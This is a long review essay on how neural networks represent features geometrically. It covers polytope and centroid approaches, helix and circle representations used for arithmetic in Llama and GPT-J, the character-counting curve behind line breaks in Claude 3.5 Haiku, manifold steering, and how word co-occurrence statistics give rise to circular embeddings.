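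The third reason concerns combinations, like those in Smith's example of coloured shapes. The sparsity penalty tends to favour an atom for each combination, since each object then needs one active atom instead of two. But if three colours and three shapes were present at once, and every pairing counted as a combination, nine combinations would be active and only six colours and shapes. The penalty would then tend to favour separate atoms for colours and shapes. The researchers argue that the model need not use whichever set of features is sparser.

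The last reason is that a computation can leave structure in the activations that later layers don't use. Suppose ten ReLU neurons receive a number x, and the next layer adds up their outputs with ten weights to approximate x². As x varies, the outputs trace a bent line through ten-dimensional space. The next layer uses only the direction given by its weights, so variation in the nine perpendicular directions has no effect on the result. The shape of the line alone doesn't show which direction is used. An autoencoder would probably return several atoms for different parts of the line, and someone looking for manifolds might take the whole line for a feature.

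In a network this small, one can find the right direction from the next layer's weights. This would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each needing ten neurons, because the functions would have to share neurons. The atoms might still look interpretable, since each would relate to a particular subtask, but their connections to the next layer would be complicated. A commenter suggested using gradients, which measure how the output changes when the activations change. In the x² example, the gradient always points along the direction the next layer reads.

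### Replies to the critique

Several commenters thought the examples were good warnings but not proof that the approach was hopeless, and the researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument. One commenter pointed out that a single layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain everything the model needs for its prediction, in a much simpler form than the weights.

Another reply was that researchers can already test whether a feature matters by intervening on it. The interventions on weekdays in Mistral and Llama showed that the models use the pattern, since changing a pattern the models did not use would not have changed their answers. The interventions did not establish that the feature is a continuous angle, because seven separate directions could have produced much the same results. One of the researchers similarly argued that a direction close to the true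 feature would pass much the same tests.

In a longer reply, a commenter questioned whether finding the wrong units does much harm. The commenter argued that if a dictionary has atoms for "red square" and "red circle", their combined effect on later layers should equal the effect of "red". Knowing that the model represents redness and squareness is useful even without knowing which of them are basic in the model, the commenter added, and people may want to describe a computation at several levels. The researchers answered that one could defend individual neurons in the same way, since they describe the activations perfectly and every feature is a combination of them. The commenter replied that people can understand "red square" but not a list of neuron outputs.

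The commenter is right if the aim is to learn which concepts are present, but the choice of units matters for predicting what a model will do in new situations, as the unicorn example shows. As remedies, the critique proposed guessing the form of the computation in advance, using activations or gradients from several layers, or decomposing the weights. Using several layers is not enough by itself. If a layer only rotates a curve, a dictionary trained to predict the rotated points from the original ones will still divide the curve into segments that the network does not use.

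### Regions instead of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) had already tried to define units by what the network does to its activations. It was motivated by the problem that making a feature stronger in one layer can change which features are present in the next. For example, suppose a feature of strength a drives two later neurons, which compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(a − 1). At strength 1 their outputs are (1, 0), and at strength 3 they are (3, 2), which is a different direction. When the researchers scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, the classification changed to cheetah.

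One proposal is to describe the network by regions of its input space. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of its inputs into two halves, one where it is active and one where its output is zero. Together, many neurons cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope the same neurons are active everywhere, so the network applies a single affine map, y = Ax + b. Each polytope has its own spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are active. Neighbouring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is active and usually have similar maps, so the proposed feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps.

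Black and colleagues tested three predictions:

- A direction with several unrelated meanings should pass through regions that each have one meaning. Most of the clusters they found in an image classifier and in GPT-2 did have one meaning, even when they clustered only the spline codes. But when they used a standard method to find directions in the same models, most of those had a single meaning too, so this result gives little reason to prefer regions.
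- Boundaries between polytopes should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, though the difference was small. It grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.
- As an activation vector gets longer, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. Instead, the densest boundaries lay about halfway back towards the origin, and the class often changed further out, where there were few.

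The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and nobody knew how to break a region down into features that make sense independently. Black and colleagues were not sure that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The proposal does limit Olah's condition that scaling a vector changes only the feature's intensity, since a longer vector can keep its meaning within a layer but affect later layers differently.

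### Directions among local maps

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, return to polytopes but summarise each one with a single vector. Let J be the Jacobian of some part of a network, which is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. The centroid is the sum of the rows of J:

μ = Jᵀ1

where 1 is a list of ones. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(2x) and ReLU(x + 3y). When both are active, the rows are (2, 0) and (1, 3), so the centroid is (3, 3). When only the first is active, it is (2, 0). In a ReLU network every point in a polytope has the same centroid, and in a smooth network such as a transformer the centroid varies gradually. The hypothesis is that features are directions in the space of centroids, so two inputs share a feature if the network processes them in similar ways.

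The argument for the change begins with the definition of a feature as a characteristic of the input that the network both extracts and uses. Walker and colleagues argue that linear separability is necessary for this but not sufficient. A plane may separate two groups of inputs in one layer, yet a later layer can map both groups to the same point, for example if its weights are zero or if a large negative offset switches off all its neurons. The argument that separability is not sufficient is sound, and it is a familiar objection to relying on probes alone. The proof that separability is necessary is weaker, because it assumes that a single neuron is active for only one of the groups, when a combination of neurons could distinguish them.

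Their clearest test uses pictures of clothing in ten colours. They trained networks to classify the clothing and varied how closely the colour matched the class, from random to fully predictive. A linear probe could recover the colour from the activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task. A probe on the centroids recovered it only to the extent that colour was relevant. This is the hoped-for result, but when colour matches class, a probe can get the colour right by reading the class. The centroid probe's rising accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the network used colour. Its failure when colour was random is more informative.

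The other tests compare how useful centroids and activations are. In the image models DINOv2 and DINOv3, dictionaries trained on centroids gave better classification of new images than those trained on activations, and their atoms matched more closely across the two models. In GPT2-Large, the researchers removed each neuron of one layer in turn and measured how much the centroid changed. A neuron that earlier work had linked to predicting the word "an" ranked at about the 99.8th percentile, though they report this for only one prompt.

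Walker and colleagues trained probes on centroids and activations from Llama 3.1 8B to separate likely from unlikely text, then tested them on true and false statements. The centroid probes transferred better. The researchers conclude that centroids capture the action of producing a true statement, but true statements are often also more likely, so the probes may have detected plausibility instead. Extracting the centroids took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for the activations.

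Centroids are a reasonable answer to the first problem in Apollo Research's critique, because patterns that later layers don't use tend to drop out of the Jacobian. They help less with Bushnaq's counterexample, because a centroid adds together the effects of every circuit in that part of the network, so the effects of circuits that read animals and circuits that read attributes end up in the same vector. The sum also misses any feature that raises one output exactly as much as it lowers another, because the two effects cancel. None of the tests involves a cyclic concept, so it is unclear whether the weekdays would form a ring among the centroids.

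Taking units directly from the weights could separate the circuits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Training favours sets of pieces in which only a few are needed on any input, and an adversary tries to disrupt the output by removing combinations of the unneeded pieces. The method produced interpretable pieces in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and the researchers report less feature splitting than with dictionaries of activations. In the animal example, such pieces should reveal both lists of features, because each circuit's weights determine what it reads. One of the researchers conceded in a discussion of the paper that the method would struggle to separate many circuits that were all in use on every token. The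 results so far come from small or unusual models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied transformers trained to have mostly zero weights and found a single short description for 12 to 31 per cent of the weights.

### From memorised cases to primitives

All these proposals assume that a network has one correct set of units. Lawrence Chan, who worked with Nanda on the modular addition networks, doubts that researchers need to assume this. People often define features as the primitives of the algorithm a network runs, but there may be no unique, clean algorithm to find. He suggests a spectrum of features, from memorised cases at one end to true primitives of the computation at the other. In the middle are classes of inputs that the network treats alike, as in a proof by cases.

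His example is a network that names four kinds of object: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer represents whether the object is red and whether it is a cube, and the next layer uses both to choose the name. Researchers who examine the network on twenty images could say that the earlier layer has two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or twenty (one for each image). All three descriptions correctly predict what the network does with those images.

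An autoencoder might move along this spectrum as its dictionary grows from two atoms to four and then to twenty. The network may also represent minor details, such as a furry surface that makes a blue egg more likely. If these details push the vectors for the four objects out of a single plane, four separate atoms can reconstruct the activations better than two. Chan now thinks that dividing inputs into cases is valuable even if the autoencoder fails to find the primitives, though he once thought such autoencoders were useless. As in debugging, the division lets a researcher check four kinds of object instead of every possible image. Some knowledge, such as celebrities' birthdays, may consist only of memorised cases.

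Even in very small networks, it is hard to know when one has reached the primitives. Chan describes three successive explanations of the layer of neurons that combines the two inputs in a modular addition network. In 2023 he and his colleagues checked every possible input and found that the layer multiplies sines and cosines together, but they did not explain how. He later guessed that it approximates two squares and takes their difference, using the identity

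xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Further work found that the layer instead approximates a trigonometric integral whose value is the correct answer. The two later explanations differ on the mechanism, but neither overturned the 2023 account of what the layer computes. As far as Chan knows, the only features researchers can confidently call true primitives come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

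In disputes about linearity, he advises asking whether the features in a supposed counterexample are the only ones that could describe the network's behaviour. Some descriptions are still better than others. The list of twenty images can't be used to predict the network's response to a twenty-first, and the list of four objects can't be used to predict its response to a green cube. A researcher who knows that the network handles shape separately, however, would expect it to respond to the green cube partly as a cube. Formal tests for whether a network uses a particular variable build on such differences.

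The weekdays could be described as seven separate states, which would be a case analysis, or as an angle, which would be a candidate for a primitive. The two descriptions differ only at the points between days. When Gupta and colleagues moved Llama's activations halfway from one day to the next, the predicted hour hardly changed, which favours the seven states for that task. The result doesn't show whether Llama uses the angle when it adds two days to Monday.

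## Networks that compute on curved representations (2025 to 2026)

Experiments from May 2026 suggest that when Llama adds two days to Monday, it converts the day to a number, does ordinary addition and converts the sum back to a day. It apparently doesn't move around a circular representation of the weekdays. The addition uses circular representations of numbers, which researchers had found in Llama and two other models the year before.

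### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. These are open models with six to eight billion parameters, and they solve between 77 and 98 per cent of the problems. In GPT-J, the activation vectors for numbers moved steadily in one direction as the numbers grew, and they also had components that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers combined these patterns in a formula that builds the activation vector for a number a from nine quantities, each multiplied by its own vector:

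a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With T = 10 alone, this would trace a helix with ten numbers per turn, so numbers that share a last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, would lie directly above one another. The full shape winds around several circles at once.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this shape by giving it a problem with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation vector at that number with the helix's point for the right number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. They repeated the test with three other replacement vectors: the model's actual vector for the right number, a reconstruction from principal components, and a polynomial in *a*. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

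| Problem | Actual vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix preserved the information needed for addition and subtraction better than the principal components did. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it fits any data. But the principal components did better on three of the other problems, so GPT-J's representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix does not capture.

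Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add using the Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues had found in their small network. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position in the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b describes the activations better than 27 principal components do.

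This is good evidence about how GPT-J stores the sum, but weaker evidence about how it computes it. The researchers could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that the Clock method requires, and the Pizza method starts from the same kind of circle. They also cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which individual neurons apply separate rules of thumb. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

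### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and did the same for weekdays and hours. The model was almost perfect when the answer came before the end of the cycle. When the sum passed the end once, accuracy fell to 68 per cent for months, 88 for weekdays and 81 for hours. If the model were rotating a circle, accuracy should not fall, because adding four months is the same rotation from November as from January.

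To locate the addition, the researchers trained a projection onto a small subspace so that copying its contents from one prompt to another would change a single quantity, such as the starting month. At the last position in the prompt, just before the neurons of layer 18, they could change the starting point or the number of steps separately, with over 95 per cent success. Just after those neurons, success for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the researchers could change the answer instead. So the neurons of layer 18 seem to combine the two inputs. Neither the months nor the weekdays formed a clear circle at that position until layers 22 to 25, although the weekdays formed one throughout at the position of the day's name.

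Copying the answer's subspace between different kinds of problem showed that, for questions about months, the neurons had computed a sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14, the sum of six and eight (August is the eighth month). Month problems with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but copying from them produced different numbers. Over 60 per cent of these transfers gave the expected sum, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and none gave a month. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but 63 per cent of transfers from such failed problems gave the right sum, so in those cases its mistake came in converting the sum to a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made Llama answer February.

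Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, perform most of this computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-10 group add up to a vector at the angle for 2, the last digit of 22. Two other neurons indicate whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers.

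The researchers also trained probes to find these circles in ordinary addition problems, then used the probes to set the angles in calendar questions. For example, changing the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such edits generally worked, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

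The periods largely match those Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Together, the transfers and the removal of neurons are strong evidence that Llama does addition on circles. Each circle lies in its own plane, which fits Engels and colleagues' sum of subspaces. It is less clear whether the finding extends to other models, or to questions such as "four months before July", which Feucht and colleagues did not study.

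Their account also changes how to interpret the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues changed the model's answer by moving a day around the circle, but the circle's plane may only encode which day the prompt mentions. If Llama then looks up a number for that day, the lookup could work just as well with Tuesday and Friday swapped on the circle. Mendel's idealised model, which adds days by rotation, does not describe Llama, and the circle's calendar order needs another explanation.

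### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a network using a curve concerns line breaks. To predict where a line ends in text of limited width, a model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. But a language model receives tokens, which do not come with a character count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first released in October 2025. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the new breaks well at every width.

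In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 10 with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activation vectors for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions, which contain 95 per cent of the variation between the averages. A linear probe can still predict the count from the activations after layer 1, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), because it needs only one direction along which the curve keeps rising. This accuracy can make the count look like a quantity stored along a single direction.

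The researchers explain the curve as a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either so close together that noise would blur them, or so spread out that some vectors would be far longer than others. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish.

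Because of the bending, each count's vector is similar to those of its neighbours, points away from those somewhat further off, and is slightly similar again to those beyond. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by taking 150-dimensional vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing them into five dimensions while preserving the similarities as well as possible. In superposition terms, the unwanted similarities are interference.

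Two interventions connect the curve to the model's predictions. In the first, the researchers erased the subspace containing the curve and, as a baseline, a random subspace of the same size. Erasing the curve's subspace made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed them elsewhere. In the second, they changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average vector for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

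### Comparing the count with the width

The model represents the line width on a separate curve, which it stores at the newline tokens. An attention head compares the current count, contained in its query vector, with the width of an earlier line, contained in its key vector.

A simplified version with circles shows why curvature helps. Put count i at the angle wi and width k at the angle wk, and let the head rotate the count by wε before comparing them. The match is then

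cos(w(i + ε − k))

which is greatest when the line has exactly ε characters left. If both quantities were single numbers along a line, the match would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement in the head's weights. Before the head transforms them, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the count equals the width, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count's vector is most similar to the vector for a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. This holds across the range of widths, so the same transformation detects the end of both 60-character and 140-character lines. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

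One such head is not enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The researchers therefore predicted that there must be others, and they found several, each with a different offset. The heads' combined output forms a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances. Erasing those two dimensions again mainly damaged the model's ability to predict line breaks, and changing the position on the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break.

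The last step involves hardly any curvature. Near its end, the network represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in almost orthogonal subspaces. Because the activation vector contains the sum of these two representations, a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position where the line ended above one where it continued 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the decision to three dimensions, and some from wrong predictions of the next word.

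Many heads together produce the count. Each important head in the first layer roughly estimates it from the number of tokens since the last newline, assuming about four characters per token, and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's estimates lie roughly along a ray, and adding the heads' estimates produces the curve. Some of these heads also respond to "@@", which marks sections in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew their attention away from the newline and disrupted the predicted line break. Most other pairs of characters had much less effect.

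### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in two ways. The first uses a dictionary of 10 million atoms, ten of which respond to the number of characters so far, each over its own range. At the word "called" in the example, an atom covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and another covering 45 to 65 are both active. The strengths of the two or three active atoms determine the position on the curve, and the ten together reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks. The second description has one feature, the count, whose value is a position on the curve.

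They regard both descriptions as true, up to reconstruction error, but consider the first, in terms of atoms, needlessly complicated. Using it to describe the head that compares count and width requires listing how strongly each count atom interacts with each width atom, extra detail they call a "complexity tax". In the second description, the head slides one curve along the other.

The team still needed the atoms to make the discovery. They had first tried to understand the task using only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The atoms showed them that the model keeps the count separate from the line width, and where it stores each. Dictionaries of three different sizes also divided the curve into similar ranges, although some atoms split further according to line width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the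 line fixes where the ranges fall. A ring has no starting point, which may be why the atoms in Engels and colleagues' artificial circle had arbitrary positions.

The interventions are consistent with both descriptions, the curve and the ten atoms. Erasing the subspace removes both, and moving from the average for 42 to the average for another count changes both the position on the curve and the strengths of the atoms. The head's weights are better evidence that the arrangement matters, because if the vectors for 60 and 120 characters changed places, the same transformation would no longer match either with the right width. Mendel had argued that the positions of features carry information the network computes with, and the line-breaking circuit is a much better example of this than the weekdays.

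Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis on that model. The researchers shared diagrams of the atoms involved in line breaking in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. These are a starting point for a replication, but they don't show that the smaller models compare curves the same way.

### Steering along a curve

If a model uses a curve, moving an activation vector along it should change the output in an orderly way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Several of them had also worked on the study of Llama's addition.

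They took the activation vectors at layer 28, at the last position in the prompt, and averaged them over all problems with the same answer. For weekdays this gives seven points. They then fitted a spline, a smooth curve assembled from short pieces, so that it passed exactly through all the points. To steer from Monday to Thursday, they set the activation vector to 50 successive positions along the curve and recorded the model's probabilities for each day. The usual alternative is a straight line between the two averages h₀ and h₁:

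(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁, as t goes from 0 to 1

Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Around the midpoint, the combined probability of all unrelated words sometimes exceeded that of any single day, month, letter or age.

For a numerical comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer, and added up how far the outputs deviated from it during steering. They also worked in reverse, starting from a straight path and adjusting the activation vectors until the outputs followed the output curve. They then measured how well the adjusted path fitted the activation curve, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

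| Task | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | Fit to the curve, adjusted path | Fit to the curve, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The method also works on surfaces. The researchers assigned 25 unrelated nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid. They then gave Llama a list of over 2,000 words, made by repeatedly stepping to a neighbouring square and recording its noun. The activations for the nouns came to lie on a curved sheet that preserved the layout of the grid. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row the model predicted and left the column almost unchanged.

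### A car in a valley

The clearest pictures come from a small network trained on Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The network turns each video frame into 64 numbers, combines them with the driver's action and its memory of earlier frames, and predicts the next frame. Wurgaft and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times, grouped the frames by the car's position and fitted a spline through each group's average activation. The curve almost closes on itself because frames with the car at the far wall and at the goal have similar activations.

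They then steered the car from position −0.4, near the bottom of the valley, to 0.4, high on the slope, in 20 steps. Along the curve, the predicted frames show the car climbing smoothly. Along the straight line, the car blurs or seems to be in several places, then appears abruptly at its destination.

The paper also reports that distance along this curve has a correlation of 0.99 with distance in behaviour, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance. But "behaviour" here means a set of probabilities for the car's position, not the predicted frame. The researchers calculated these probabilities from how close an activation vector lies to each point on the fitted curve. Because both measurements are based on the same curve, they are bound to agree to some extent, so the predicted frames are better evidence than the correlation.

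### Why straight paths fail

From these results, Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the right units for analysing causes inside a network are coordinates along manifolds. The experiments show that the path between two points matters, since both methods start and finish at the same answers. They don't rule out the simpler explanation that the later parts of the network respond unpredictably to points in the middle of the straight line because they have never received anything like them.

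Raw images have the same property. The average of two photographs of a car in different places shows two faint cars, while a sequence of real photographs between those places shows one car moving. The photographs lie on a curve in the space of possible images, but this does not make the curve a unit of any computation. A network that converted frames to activations and back without using the car's position for anything could produce the same two faint cars.

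The reverse experiment is somewhat more convincing, because the search started from a straight path and received only the desired outputs. But a path that has to make the model answer Tuesday and then Wednesday will probably pass near the usual activations for those days, whether these are positions on a ring or separate states. For the car, the search used probabilities that the researchers had calculated from the curve, so its success is less surprising.

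If the seven days lie evenly around a circle in a plane, and the model picks the day whose direction gives the highest reading, the straight path from Monday to Thursday should not skip any days. The path passes close to the centre, but Tuesday and then Wednesday still have the highest readings on the way. If the seven days had orthogonal directions instead, the readings at the halfway point would be 0.5 for Monday and Thursday and zero for the days between, so the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. The observed jumps suggest that, at layer 28, the days differ in ways that the plane of the circle does not capture. The jumps are at least as compatible with seven separate states as with one continuous variable.

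The comparison also favours the curve in two ways. The straight method replaced the entire activation vector, while the curved method changed only the top 64 principal components and kept the others from the prompt, so some of the straight path's unusual outputs may come from losing those other components. Layer 28 is also close to the end of the 32-layer model, ten layers after the addition. The activations there already encode the answer, so a resemblance to the output probabilities is unsurprising.

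One useful control would be to move in short straight lines from each day's average to the next. On an evenly spaced ring, this path stays within about 10 per cent of the radius from the circle. If it worked as well as the spline, the benefit would come from staying near familiar states, and the curve between them would add nothing. A second control would be to fit the curve without some of the car's positions and check whether points in the gap still decode to a sharp picture of the car in the right place. Kantamneni and Tegmark did a similar test with their helix, and numbers left out of the fit fell where the formula placed them.

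Steering has so far worked on concepts whose values have an order researchers knew in advance and are the model's answers. Nobody has a comparable list of values for a concept such as refusal or flattery, so it is unclear what curve to fit. Wurgaft and colleagues changed only final answers, and they leave controlling intermediate quantities to future work. The line-breaking study changed an intermediate quantity and identified the weights that use it. This is stronger evidence of computation on a curve than smooth steering, although one can still describe the same computation as interactions between ten count features and a family of width features.

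## Whether data statistics explain feature geometry (2026)

GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but can't add days, and Llama seems to add them without moving around its circle. So something other than arithmetic must put the days in order. The order may come from the training text, where some days and months appear together more often than others. This explanation gives defenders of superposition their best reply to Mendel. They can argue that the theory, once it allows for correlated features, predicts the circles and clusters that he placed outside it.

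### Four seasons

Suppose a model represents each season with a vector, and the dot product of any two vectors must equal how strongly the text associates the names of those seasons. In this example, the association is 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0 between opposite seasons.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
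| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The positions come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that change only in scale when multiplied by the table. Each pattern's scaling factor is its eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
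| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Each pattern supplies one coordinate, and a larger eigenvalue spreads the seasons further apart along that coordinate. The first pattern has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The last has no effect because its eigenvalue is zero. The other two have equal eigenvalues and put winter, spring, summer and autumn at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), up to a common scale. The seasons therefore lie in order on a circle, although the table contains only similarities between pairs.

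In the toy model's pentagon, any two features could swap places without increasing the loss, but if spring and summer swapped places here, the dot products would no longer match the table. If opposite seasons had a similarity of 0.2, the last eigenvalue would also be 0.2, and winter and summer would move slightly out of the plane in one direction while spring and autumn moved in the other. The months form a similar saddle in real models.

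### From word counts to circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a general version of this result for word embeddings. Methods such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that these methods approximately learn the strongest eigenvectors of the table

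Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. An entry is zero if the words meet only as often as chance predicts. If they meet twice as often, it is 0.67.

The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the association between two words depends only on the distance between them. March would then go with May exactly as August goes with October. For words evenly spaced around a cycle, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place, as with the seasons. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. If x runs from −1 to 1 around the cycle of n words, the vector for the word at x is

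√(2/n) × [√λ₁ cos πx, √λ₁ sin πx, √λ₂ cos 2πx, √λ₂ sin 2πx, …]

In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. The slowest waves therefore have the largest eigenvalues, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in later components. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

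The theorem also assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions for every pattern in the table and that no eigenvalue is negative. Real text violates the second condition, with about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The proof still works under a weaker assumption, but the simpler formula usually gets the overall size of the shape wrong while correctly predicting the waves' frequencies and relative sizes.

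Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and found the predicted circle of months and curve of years. Activations from Gemma 2 2B had much the same shapes. Some departures from these shapes also support the theory. "May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma the prompt "The month of the year is May" largely corrects this. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that those years are not interchangeable with others. For US states, a model based only on distance predicted gradual variation across the map, which appeared in both the embeddings and Gemma. The researchers chose that model's parameters by eye, so the match for the states is only qualitative.

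In one test, the researchers set the table's entries for all pairs of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. With 25,000 words represented in 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, so the time of year is one of the strongest patterns in the table, and changing 144 of its 625 million entries hardly disturbs it. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers picked the seasonal words by their association with the months, so the test shows that a few well-chosen words can restore the order, not that any ten words would.

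Word2vec produces a circle of months even though it has no later layers that calculate with its vectors. Finding such a circle in a language model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model calculates with the circle.

### What distances on a curve measure

If text statistics can produce a curve, distances along it might also have a meaning. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two. Hue could be a circle, historical time a line and a hierarchy a tree. A feature that is only present or absent has one value.

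They assume that the network gives each value its own unit-length vector and that this assignment is continuous, so a cycle of values has to become a loop. They also assume that, for values a small distance d apart, the cosine between their vectors is some function g(d²) that decreases from 1. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, which for small d is about −2g′(0)d². Straight-line distance is then proportional to d, and adding up many small steps gives

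length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

Distance along the curve is therefore proportional to distance in the concept, even when the straight-line distance between two far-apart points is misleading.

In an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance around the loop formed by the dates of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colours appeared in the order of the colour wheel, but the distances between them matched distances on the wheel only weakly. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were almost perfectly in order, but recent years were further apart. Measuring time by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

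Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithm after ordinary distance had failed. Some scale will fit any open curve, so the support comes from the simplicity of the formula. A logarithmic scale also makes sense for a model trained on text that discusses recent years more. But it contradicts strict translation symmetry, under which every decade would have the same length. Karkada and colleagues used different text and models, so each finding may hold for its own data.

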